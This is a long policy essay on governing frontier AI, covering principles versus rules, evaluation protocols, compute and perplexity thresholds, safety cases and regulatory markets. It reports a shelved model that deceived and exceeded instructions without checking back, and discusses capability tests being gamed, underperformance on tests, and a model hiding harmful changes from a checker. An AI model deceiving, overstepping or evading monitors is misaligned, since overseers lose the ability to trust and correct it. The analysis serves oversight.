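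- AI ethics should draw on decades of work in computing ethics, because medical ethics assumes that the research is worth doing in the first place.
- Developers should go beyond ethical principles and practise Responsible Innovation, in which they anticipate effects, include the public, reflect on their own assumptions and change course in response.

The third lesson is closest to the goal-based approach of Allen and colleagues. Ulnicane and colleagues describe a shift in innovation policy away from pursuing growth and national prestige and towards solving problems such as climate change, inequality and ageing populations. They want AI policy to make the same shift. The public would help choose the problems, and policymakers would pay more attention to how people use a technology after it is built.

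Most of the support for this lesson comes from other scholars' frameworks. These show that many researchers and some governments have adopted the aim, but they don't measure whether technologies steered towards social problems did more good than others. One debate that the paper cites suggests a limit to the lesson. In *The Moon and the Ghetto* (1977), the economist Richard Nelson asked why a country that could land people on the Moon made so little progress against poverty in its cities. Part of the answer is that some problems are not mainly technical. For example, a government could fund an excellent AI tutor for poor schools when the pupils' main problem is that their families keep having to move house.

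The early internet is better evidence that a government can steer a technology without detailed rules, since government funding and purchasing shaped it for decades. But the goal was technical, and engineers could tell whether two networks were connected. It is much harder to establish whether AI has met a goal like reducing inequality.

The evidence for the other lessons is uneven too. Ulnicane and colleagues warn that businesses can capture forums meant for public participation because they are better organised and funded, and report that early AI forums faced this risk. Responsible Innovation has mostly been used in individual laboratories and research projects, so it has had little testing on an industry as large as AI. Asilomar is only partial evidence for including the public, because scientists wrote the recommendations while most of the outsiders watched.

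### Choosing the analogy to suit the conclusion

Ulnicane and colleagues found that some policy documents used history selectively. The consulting firm Accenture cited the internet as proof that a basic technology "can serve everyone", and another document used the commercial internet of the 1990s to recommend pro-growth policies. Neither document discussed surveillance or the people the internet left behind.

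The encryption story can be used just as easily to support different conclusions. Meredith Whittaker, president of the Signal Foundation, which runs an encrypted messaging app, discusses the same decade in *AI, Encryption, and the Sins of the 90s* (2024). The cr.yp.to blog (2024) quotes her account of the "crypto wars" and the end of the controls in 1999, which is much the same history that Sinofsky uses. But Whittaker's concern is mass surveillance by companies, which gives little support for leaving them alone. The nuclear story can also support a national monopoly, an international agency or a ban.

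Sinofsky held his view before he wrote the essay. In 2023 he published pieces such as *Regulating AI by Executive Order is the Real AI Risk*, and Console's *Dev War Stories* (2023) described him as a board partner at Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm with stakes in many AI companies. This background is a reason to check which cases his argument leaves out, but it doesn't make the argument wrong. Someone who worked in software during the encryption disputes could well oppose early rules because of those disputes.

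Vermeer's selection is biased because he started with analogies that advocates had already made popular. It omits medicines and aircraft, although both involve testing dangerous products before sale. He admits in a footnote that the features he uses to match AI with nuclear technology could also describe driverless cars. If the same features fit two technologies with such different regulators, a government can't use those features alone to decide which model to copy.

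A fairer method would choose the feature first and then look at every case that has it. Vermeer's own cases allow a rough test. Nuclear technology, where governance mostly worked, involves physical things that officials can control, while encryption, where it mostly failed, does not. But embryo editing also needs cells, clinics and patients, and the rules failed there in 2018. Agreement about norms fits the cases better, since it was strong at Asilomar and had collapsed in the later years of encryption control. However, people who already know the outcome can easily find agreement after a success or call it weak after a failure. Before the edited babies were born, many scientists had opposed the practice and Chinese regulations forbade it, which might have looked like agreement at the time.

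It would also help to compare parts of AI separately, because data centres are more like nuclear facilities than encryption software, while downloadable models are more like encryption software. Advocates could say in advance when their comparison would stop applying. Someone who relies on the nuclear comparison could state how few chips a dangerous model would need for inspections to become pointless, and someone who relies on the encryption comparison could name the kind of incident that would justify a new rule.

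## Should safety duties for frontier AI developers start as principles?

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends that safety duties for frontier AI developers start as broad principles and become more specific as good practice emerges. Legislatures would first require developers to follow principles such as keeping the risks from their systems at an acceptable level. Regulators and independent third parties would closely oversee how developers applied them, while governments urgently built up the expertise to judge the results. Recombinant DNA research followed the same order, moving from a broad principle in 1975 to detailed guidelines in 1976.

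Schuett and colleagues propose that a regulator supervise developers closely. It could demand information, overrule a company's interpretation of a principle and perhaps keep staff permanently in the company's offices. This regime would apply only to frontier developers, and the great majority of AI companies would have lighter duties.

### How exact a duty should be

Schuett and colleagues choose the wording of each duty separately. Four questions limit how exact it should be:

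- How well do people understand the risk?
- Is it clear what conduct would reduce it?
- How much does legal certainty matter?
- Do firms' incentives match the purpose of the law?

An exact rule makes sense if people understand the danger and know what reduces it. Exact rules usually provide more legal certainty too, although a firm may find a long list of technical rules harder to follow than a simple principle. If firms gain from causing harm, a regulator needs either to set an exact rule or to closely oversee how firms follow a vague one.

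The legislature, a regulator or a body that writes technical standards could add the detail. The job should go to whoever has the expertise and can revise the text quickly, but it also matters whether that body shares the law's purpose and whether anyone can overrule it. For example, a legislature might require developers to protect their models from theft, a regulator might add that staff need two forms of identification to reach the model weights, and a standards body might specify the type of hardware key. But if the industry dominated the standards body, the regulator would do better to write that part itself.

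Duties can also become less specific over time. American regulators began with specific requirements for nuclear power plants and moved towards principles from the 1990s, because the requirements were burdensome and had not prevented accidents such as Three Mile Island. Schuett and colleagues point out that the first nuclear regulators knew more than the industry did, because nuclear technology came from the military, whereas AI regulators start out knowing less than the industry does.

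### Model evaluation, from principle to protocol

Schuett and colleagues apply their questions to nine safety practices that the UK government listed in 2023. One is model evaluation, which means testing a model for dangerous capabilities. A law could require it in at least three ways:

- **Developers must use adequate methods to test their systems.** This is the broadest version.
- **Developers must evaluate their models for named dangers and have people attack them to find weaknesses.** The law could add that independent testers must take part and that the results must inform the decision to release.
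- **Developers must run a fixed set of 200 tasks ten times each, and may not release a model that completes more than 20% of them.** The numbers here are invented, but a full protocol would need to be about this exact.

The protocol's difficulty is elicitation, or drawing out everything a model can do. Suppose a model completes 12% of the tasks when a tester simply asks, and 30% after engineers give it suitable tools and instructions. The developer could run the protocol without those tools, report 12% and release the model. The protocol could require tools, but the best ones vary from model to model, and the developer's engineers usually know which they are. Schuett and colleagues therefore want even technical standards on evaluation to stay broad for now.

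Protocols also go out of date. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, estimates the length of task that a model has a 50% chance of completing, measured by the time a person would need. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that only five of METR's 228 tasks would take a person 16 hours or more. When Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached that range, METR could no longer give a precise figure. If a law had prescribed those 228 tasks, the required tests would have stopped distinguishing between strong models when the differences mattered most. A broad duty would not have supplied longer tasks either, but it would have left the developer responsible for finding some.

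The table shows where Schuett and colleagues place the other eight practices.

| Duty | How exact at first | Who adds the detail |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt a safety framework | Broad | Developers, under a regulator's supervision |
| Report on models and incidents | Quite exact | Regulators |
| Protect systems from theft | In between | Regulators and standards bodies, with help from national security experts |
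| Let outsiders report vulnerabilities | Exact for ordinary software faults, broader for faults peculiar to AI | Regulators for software faults; standards bodies and companies for the rest |
| Label AI-generated material | Fairly exact, but broader for AI agents | Standards bodies, drawing on companies' expertise |
| Research the risks of AI | Broad, but more exact on access for outside researchers | Government institutes suggest priorities; researchers choose methods |
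| Prevent and monitor misuse | Broad | Standards bodies set targets; developers choose methods |
| Check training data | Broad | Mostly developers |

The case for an exact rule is clearest for reporting, because governments already know roughly what to ask and companies have commercial reasons to withhold information.

### Seven assumptions

Schuett and colleagues state seven assumptions on which the case for starting with principles depends. They accept that a more rule-based approach might be better if some of these assumptions are wrong.

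| | Assumption | What follows from it |
|---|---|---|
| A | People understand the risks of frontier AI poorly, and the risks change quickly | Duties must be easy to adapt |
| B | Many safety practices are immature | An exact rule might require the wrong thing |
| C | Developers are best placed to invent better practices | They need room to choose their methods |
| D | Developers' incentives differ from the public interest | Someone must watch them closely |
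| E | Regulators lack expertise and information | Developers must work out what is adequate |
| F | Regulators can judge a company's practices better than they can write detailed rules | Regulators should review what companies propose |
| G | Frontier developers can cope with legal uncertainty | Vague duties will not ruin them |

The risks are still changing quickly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate is rough, and METR would not be surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Rapid change supports flexible duties, but it also makes the plan to move gradually towards rules harder to carry out.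 If the doubled pace holds, a regulator that takes two years to hire and train its staff will face models that have advanced as much as they would have in four years at the old pace.

Safety practices have not caught up with frontier models. METR could not measure Mythos Preview precisely. It also questioned the survey evidence in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, because its own research had found it hard to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. But some tests now work well enough to act on, since OpenAI cancelled a release because of its test results.

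Developers still have an advantage in inventing safeguards. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) describes having Claude train other models to reduce ten kinds of failure, such as violating people's privacy. Claude found fixes for all ten that improved scores on the relevant benchmarks without making the models less capable. Few outside researchers have comparable models and computing power. But the benchmarks cover failures that people already know how to measure, and Anthropic itself says that measuring the success of alignment research is enormously challenging. The experiment is a good reason to let developers choose their methods, but not to let them decide when those methods are good enough.

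Frontier developers can also survive legal uncertainty. Anthropic got through the American export restrictions of June 2026, and OpenAI survived abandoning a finished model. But a company that survives an unpredictable regulator may still waste a lot of effort guessing what the regulator wants.

The assumptions about incentives and about regulators' abilities are harder to test, and two episodes from 2026 bear on them directly.

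### What METR found at Anthropic

In August 2026, Anthropic published a report on the risks of its own models. By then, Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code going into the company's production systems, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). In the published version, the company acknowledged that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

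Anthropic was less confident in the private version. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the company's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

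The public wording was arithmetically defensible, since 1.97 is less than 2, but it left out the company's doubts, and a reader could easily have imagined a comfortable gap. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from the models in question was low, but also thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its own early warning threshold.

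METR could find this out because Anthropic gave it access. Its staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at the company for over eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models for the work. Other reviews have had much less information. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed another part of the August report for METR using only the company's internal version. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted that review, but did neither.

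Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative about the pace of research, and described these redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a serious reason, because publishing a faster way to build AI could make the race more dangerous. But it doesn't justify keeping the evidence from a regulator that can protect secrets.

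The episode supports the assumption that outsiders can judge a developer's case without first writing detailed rules. METR had already done this with the February report. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR agreed that the risk was very low but found the evidence for this inadequate, and took account of changes it expected Anthropic to make in response. However, METR's staff are specialists, and METR gives technical help to the EU's AI Office. A new agency might not have noticed the same faults, and even an expert one would have needed both the private and public reports to compare them.

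### The model that OpenAI shelved

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. On 28 September, after The Wall Street Journal reported that the company had dropped the plan, OpenAI confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model showed what the company considered high levels of deception and went beyond what people had asked of it without checking back for directions (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

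OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra although no law required it to, which counts against the view that developers always give in to commercial pressure. The pressure was considerable, because the company expected the model to be much better at working without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). But OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra only weeks earlier, so it still had a new product to sell.

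Developers' incentives are also likely to be better for some dangers than for others. An assistant that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is a bad product as well as a dangerous one, so OpenAI's commercial interest partly matched the public's. A model that obediently helped a customer design a virus would please that customer, and most of the harm would fall on other people. One cancelled release is therefore weak evidence of how developers would handle the worst dangers.

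OpenAI also set the standard, ran the tests and decided that the model had failed. A less careful company with the same freedom could have passed the model.

### Have developers weakened their own commitments?

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, thinks developers have already misused this freedom. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, published in July 2026, alleges that all three leading developers have retreated from their safety promises or found ways around them over the past two years. ARI concludes that governments must set and enforce minimum standards.

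The article doesn't identify the commitments, so readers can't check the charge against specific promises by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) provides some evidence. It lists changes to the company's safety framework since the previous report, including updated thresholds for the automation of AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. The updated thresholds aren't necessarily weaker, and Anthropic announced the changes itself. But the company could change the thresholds without asking anyone, and it judged whether its models had reached them.

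The same report disclosed that Anthropic had failed to apply a safeguard. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) describes how the filters that block help with biological weapons were inactive for 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months. Anthropic downgraded its own February verdict as a result. This looks more like a lapse than a decision to abandon a commitment, and the public knows about it because Anthropic reported it. But during those eleven months, the company's practice fell short of its published assurances.

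These episodes don't prove ARI's charge against all three companies, and OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is evidence against it. ARI's better argument doesn't depend on any company's record. Suppose a company promises extra safeguards once a model can complete 40% of a set of 100 dangerous tasks, and its new model completes 45. The company then decides that 12 of the tasks the model completed were too easy to count. The score falls to 33 out of 88, or 37.5%, and the promise no longer applies. The company might be right, but nobody outside it can tell whether the correction was honest without seeing the tasks, and nobody can stop the company if it made the change for the wrong reason.

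### Minimum standards from outside

ARI set out its alternative in August 2026. Under ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, each of the largest developers would still write its own safety framework, but the framework would have to meet federal minimum standards. It would cover five dangers:

- chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats
- offensive cyber capability
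- automated AI research
- harmful manipulation
- autonomy, including loss of control.

For each danger, the developer would have to explain its tests, state the results that would trigger safeguards, and specify when it would notify the government.

Government examiners would assess whether the developer follows its framework and, separately, whether the framework is good enough. Private firms might eventually help with the first assessment, but the government would always do the second itself, because the result helps determine what the next set of standards requires.

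ARI calls its approach "rules-based", but it has a lot in common with the proposal from Schuett and colleagues. Both would let developers write the first version of their frameworks and would put officials inside the companies. They disagree mainly over what a regulator can do before it has much experience. Schuett and colleagues would have it review each company's practices against a broad principle. ARI would also give it binding minimum standards, built from developers' published commitments, government analysis and independent research.

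Basing standards on published commitments helps regulators make up for what they don't know, since they can require every company to match a good practice that one of them has already shown to be feasible. But it could also discourage companies from publishing ambitious commitments, because the next set of standards might make any safeguard they announce compulsory. A company that already uses a stronger safeguard might welcome this, since its rivals would have to pay for it too, but one that is only considering the safeguard would have a reason not to announce it.

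ARI's standards could never give the public a smaller margin of safety than in the previous cycle, though better science might justify simpler technical requirements. This would stop developers from quietly weakening their safeguards, but it would also make it harder to relax precautions that prove excessive, as the US National Institutes of Health did when it loosened its rules on recombinant DNA. ARI's scheme does allow fewer precautions if the danger proves smaller, since the margin would stay the same. But somebody would have to measure that margin, which is hard while acceptable risk has no measurable definition. The scheme would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it, which limits the damage a mistake could do.

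### When incentives are poor and knowledge is thin

The argument for starting with principles depends most on the assumption that regulators can judge a company's practices better than they can write rules. If they can't, a broad principle leaves developers to judge themselves, as American mortgage lenders did when regulators let them decide what was "prudent". Uncertain risks and immature practices are good reasons to avoid exact technical rules, but they don't make developers' judgement more reliable. Developers' technical skill is a reason for them to propose the methods, but not to judge their own compliance.

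Developers' incentives determine how much oversight the principles need. Schuett and colleagues say they don't know whether poor incentives are a reason to prefer principles or rules, because a company that would abuse a vague duty might also exploit the gaps in a precise one. The episodes at Anthropic and OpenAI suggest incentives are mixed. Both companies disclosed or acted on bad news about their own models, but each also kept control over the standard it had to meet.

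A regulator that distrusts developers and knows little about their technology should therefore write exact rules about information first. It doesn't need to understand how to test a model for dangerous biology to require these things:

- Developers give it the complete versions of their risk reports.
- They keep the records of every safety test, including the ones they later decide not to count.
- They let examiners in and report serious incidents by a fixed deadline.
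- They notify it before changing a threshold, and don't apply the change to a model they have already tested without its consent.

With these rules, the regulator could have seen both versions of Anthropic's estimate in August and asked why the 12 easy tasks disappeared. ARI's proposals on automated research are a good model. Developers would file figures every quarter, such as the share of computing power used for research without human involvement, and would report major changes within four business days. No company would face a penalty merely for a truthful disclosure, which matters because a company that expects punishment for bad news has a reason not to look for it.

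The duty to keep risks acceptable can remain broad, as long as the developer has to prove that it has complied. It could do this with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. British employers bear a similar burden of proof under their general duty on workplace safety. An AI developer would have to meet this burden before release, because some of the possible harm is too great to compensate afterwards.

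The drawback is that officials who can't follow a developer's safety argument may reject good models to protect themselves, or approve everything because they have no grounds to object. Courts can limit wrongful rejections. Under ARI's plan, an emergency order to halt a model would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence of severe harm. Wrongful approvals are harder to prevent, and the only real remedy is to hire people who understand the models. ARI suggests using the special hiring and pay powers of a national laboratory.

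Until those people arrive, the regulator can borrow expertise from groups like METR, but on different terms from those companies have offered. The developer should not be able to veto a review or redact what the regulator sees. If private reviewers charge fees, ARI would pass the money through a fund the regulator controls and cap how much of a reviewer's revenue can come from one developer, so that no reviewer depends on the company it reviews.

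The regulator also needs a way to tell when a practice is ready to become a rule, or the broad duties could stay broad indefinitely. One reasonable test is whether separate teams that apply the same method to the same model get similar results. If two teams tested a model for help with biological weapons and one found that it completed 12% of the tasks while the other found 30%, the method would not be ready. If both found close to 30%, and teams also got similar results when testing other developers' models, the regulator could require that method and review it with each new generation of models.

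## How can anyone check whether a goal has been met?

A regulator can enforce a duty to keep risks acceptable only if somebody can tell when a developer has broken it, preferably before anyone gets hurt. Regulators can count common harms, such as road accidents. But the worst harms from frontier AI would be rare, and the first might be irreversible, so a regulator has to check something else. It could measure a proxy, ask somebody to judge whether a model has crossed a danger threshold, demand a plan or a written safety argument, or license private organisations to do the checking.

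### Computing power as a warning line

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10^25 operations. President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

Developers usually estimate the number of operations for training a standard language model in advance by multiplying six by the number of parameters and the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data. A model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of data would take 6 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^13 operations, or 1.2 × 10^25, which is just over the European threshold and far below the American one. An inspector could check this estimate against the developer's records of chips and running time.

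Legislators count the computing operations used to train a model because models that take more computing power to train tend to be more capable, and more capable models can do more damage. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper on how laws should identify the most advanced models, describes compute as a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. Definitions with several layers of proxies are especially likely to drift away from their purpose.

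The link between compute and capability weakens as training methods improve. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) puts the improvement at around 400% a year. If that means a fivefold gain, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today will take 2 × 10^25 next year and 4 × 10^24 the year after, which puts it below both thresholds even though it is just as dangerous. Ball adds that many thresholds would have missed the early reasoning models, which gained much of their ability from further training after the main run.

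By late 2026 this had become a practical problem. In December, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that pushed the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations to train (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*). *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) points out that this total includes the later stages of training, and calls this bad news for international agreements that depend on monitoring large clusters of chips. A reply notes that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models to have used more, so the American threshold of 10^26 might still apply to those.

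Capability is also an imperfect guide to risk. Two equally capable models can pose very different risks if one has strong safeguards and anyone can download and modify the other. The 10^23 threshold for biological models reflected a similar concern, since a small model trained only on genetic data might be more dangerous than a much larger one that writes advertisements.

Lawmakers have tried several ways to fix compute thresholds. The European Commission can designate a model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations if it is capable enough, and can change the threshold. An early version of a California bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, also covered any model likely to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. The final version dropped that test and excluded models that cost less than $100 million to train, which would have exempted cheap, powerful models that the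 early version covered. Ball would regulate the company instead of the model, so that one large model would bring all of a developer's work under supervision.

With fixes like these, a compute threshold is still a reasonable way to decide which companies a regulator should look at, but it can't show whether any of their models is safe.

### OpenAI's proposal to limit perplexity

A regulator could measure what training has produced instead of what went into it. Language models first learn by predicting the next token in a text, a stage known as pretraining, and perplexity measures how well they do it. *Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) sets out the calculation. It starts with p, the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and converts it into bits of surprise with the formula −log2(p). A probability of 1/2 gives 1 bit, 1/4 gives 2 bits and 1/8 gives 3 bits.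 The loss is the average over a whole text, and perplexity is 2 raised to the power of the loss.

Suppose a model gives the next four tokens in a text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. The surprises are 1, 2, 3 and 2 bits, so the average is 2 bits and the perplexity is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A better model might give the same tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/2, for an average surprise of 1.25 bits and a perplexity of about 2.4.

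Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should compare their models by this measure and use it to inform shared safety standards. Pachocki also published OpenAI's results. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. OpenAI expects more transformative abilities to appear between 0.70 and 0.68.

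On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that the whole industry use the measure to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. But Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen to a company that didn't.

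Perplexity improves on compute in one important way, which is that it still reflects a model's ability when training becomes more efficient. If a company finds a training method that needs a fifth of the computing power, its compute figure drops while its model stays just as good at predicting text. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes two supportive comments from METR. One makes this point about efficiency, and in the other Ajeya Cotra calls perplexity a natural metric for many schemes to pace AI development.

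Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks to using it as a limit. Loss misses much of what makes models capable, it is easy to game, and limiting it would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, the later training stage in which a model earns rewards for successful answers. OpenAI's own models illustrate the first drawback. The table lists their losses and their scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, as Faisal reports them.

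| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. The scores come from a competitor's index, so OpenAI could dispute them, but its own chart supports the same conclusion. Mowshowitz observes that the chart shows little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. A regulator watching only perplexity would have seen hardly any progress in that time.

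Companies normally want their models to look good on tests, but under a limit on capability a company gains by making its model look worse. Suppose a model's loss may not fall below 0.85, and a model has a loss of 0.70 on ordinary computer code and 0.90 on unusual code. On an equal mixture of the two, its loss is 0.80, which breaks the limit. If the developer tests it on a mixture that is four-fifths unusual code, the loss rises to 0.86 and the model is allowed. The developer might have an honest reason for preferring the second mixture.

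An outside body could prevent that by keeping a secret collection of text and running every company's model on it. It would also have to measure surprise per character, because companies divide text into tokens differently, which changes the score. Without a shared test, even honest companies can't apply a common number. Kaplan notes that only the shapes of the two companies' curves are comparable, since each uses its own data and units. A shared test would still miss whatever a model learns after pretraining, which is the more serious fault.

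The disagreement is narrower than it first appears, because Pachocki had suggested limits based on loss together with other measurements. Kaplan also supports sharing loss data, but would base limits on a capability score taken after all training, direct tests of whether a model can evade safety monitors, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Auditors inside the companies would verify the results. These measures cover more of the danger but are harder to apply. A developer could hold back effort on a capability test as easily as it could choose awkward text for measuring loss, and METR needed eleven weeks inside Anthropic to produce a rough estimate of how much faster Anthropic's models were improving.

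Neither side has shown where a limit should go. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. OpenAI's range of 0.68 to 0.70 is a forecast about the next part of a curve whose earlier parts nobody predicted.

### Anthropic's verdict on its own speed

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI that accelerates AI research. According to SmarterX, an AI education company, the threshold is met if Anthropic's rate of progress has been observed to double or is expected to double. In an amended securities filing on 10 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

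The number in the threshold is exact, but applying it takes judgement. METR's estimate of a doubling, published five days earlier, was too rough to show whether the company was above or below 2.

Counting expected effects lets a company act sooner. Suppose the newest model makes research 1.7 times as fast, and each new model adds 0.4. A company that waits to observe a doubling will find out only when the next model is making research 2.1 times as fast. If it can act on the forecast, it can strengthen its security before training that model.

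Nobody can refute a forecast on the day it is made. With the same evidence, Anthropic could have forecast a factor of 1.9 and announced that it was still below the threshold, and no outsider could have proved otherwise. Its actual decision is easier to believe than that one would have been, because companies don't usually bring extra duties on themselves. But the announcement appeared in a document for investors, some of whom may well regard faster research as good news.

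Judgement would be easier to check if companies had to record their forecasts in advance, with probabilities. If a company gives a 30% chance to each of ten harmful events and seven of them happen, it has been far too optimistic about its safety margin. But with only a few major models a year, such a record would take a long time to build. Letting someone else make the judgement as well would be quicker. The European Commission, for example, can designate a model below the compute threshold even if the developer disagrees.

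### Plans that an inspector can read

Coglianese and Lazer divide a firm's work into planning, acting and producing results, and a regulator can step in at any stage. If firms are alike, the regulator can require the same precaution of all of them. If it can measure results, it can set a limit on them and let firms choose their methods. Requiring a plan, which is called management-based regulation, makes most sense when firms differ a lot and results are hard to measure.

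Food safety is one of their main examples. Testing a chicken pie for salmonella destroys it, so a factory can't test every pie it sells. American meat and poultry plants therefore have to follow a system called hazard analysis and critical control points. A factory making cooked chicken lists what could go wrong, finds the step that kills the bacteria, and sets a limit for that step, such as a minimum of 74 °C at the centre of the meat. Staff measure each batch, record the result, and follow a prepared procedure if a batch falls short.

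If these records show exactly 74.0 °C for every batch in a month, an inspector can infer that somebody probably filled them in from memory. If a factory has never recorded a failure, the inspector can check whether it has excellent ovens or a broken thermometer.

Requiring firms to write plans can also change what they do, even if the law doesn't make them carry the plans out. A Massachusetts law of 1989 required factories that used large amounts of toxic chemicals to plan how to use less, but not to follow the plans. In a 2007 study, the economist Lori Bennear found that American plants in states with such laws cut their reported toxic releases by more than plants in other states. One explanation is that managers found savings they had overlooked while writing the plans. If so, requiring plans would not do much to encourage precautions that only cost money.

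California applies the same approach to AI by requiring companies to write safety frameworks and follow them. Food inspectors know from decades of experiments that enough heat kills salmonella, but nobody has comparable evidence for most AI safeguards. A developer could test a model every month as promised, keep perfect records, and still miss the dangerous behaviour. An inspector could then confirm only that the company had kept its promise.

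### Safety cases

A safety case goes further than a plan because its author must argue that the precautions will be enough. After the Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people in 1988, Lord Cullen's public inquiry recommended safety cases for Britain's offshore oil and gas industry. Under regulations made in 1992, operators can run a platform only if a regulator has accepted their safety case. Nuclear and railway operators have used similar documents.

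For AI, imagine that a bank wants a model to write and install software overnight, while no engineer is watching. The developer might offer this case:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Main claim | The model will not cause serious damage while working unattended |
| Argument 1 | It cannot reach the systems that move money |
| Evidence | An outside team spent two weeks trying to reach them through the model's account, and failed |
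| Argument 2 | An automatic checker will stop harmful changes to other software |
| Evidence | Engineers planted 200 harmful changes, and the checker stopped 196 |
| Argument 3 | The bank can quickly undo anything the checker misses |
| Evidence | In twelve drills, staff restored the old software within ten minutes |

The layout makes the weak points easier to find. The checker missed 2% of the planted changes, so at that rate, if the model made 1,000 harmful changes, about 20 would get through. The real miss rate could be much higher, because human engineers wrote the planted changes and a capable model might hide its own more skilfully. The drills measure how fast staff can act once they notice a problem, but a change that copied customers' data might go unnoticed for months, and restoring the software would not retrieve the copies. A reviewer could ask for a test with changes written by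 another model, or suggest a narrower claim.

People who write a safety case usually know beforehand what it is supposed to conclude. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a recent safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people who produced it had assumed the aircraft was safe because the type had flown for thirty years. They left open about 40% of the hazards they identified and did not classify another 30%. The firm hired as independent adviser did not check the work properly. Haddon-Cave recommended calling such documents risk cases, to remind the people writing them to look for dangers.

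An AI developer may have more at stake than the Nimrod's contractors did, since it has already paid to train the model and may have announced a release date. A new name wouldn't change that. Giving a second team the same data, and the time and money to argue that the model is unsafe, would help more. The developer could also state in advance which result would make it withdraw each claim. In the bank's example, it might promise to abandon the second argument if the checker missed more than ten planted changes. If the checker then missed 14, the developer could not say afterwards that its target had been to stop only 90%.

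### Regulators that compete for customers

All these checks need more technical skill than most governments have. In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2026) propose buying that skill from private companies. Gillian Hadfield is a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark works at Anthropic, which such a system might regulate. They argue that governments struggle to turn legal requirements into technical ones, but that leaving this to industry lets private companies make choices about values that voters should make.

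Under their scheme, a government decides what outcome it wants and licenses private regulators to make sure companies achieve it. Companies must buy the services of a licensed regulator, but can choose which one. Suppose a government requires banks to keep the share of fraudulent payments approved by their AI systems below 1 in 10,000. One private regulator might write detailed rules and send inspectors, while another might connect its own software to the banks' systems and sample transactions automatically. The government audits the regulators, and can withdraw a regulator's licence if its clients keep missing the target. Competition is meant to push regulators to invent cheaper and better ways to check.

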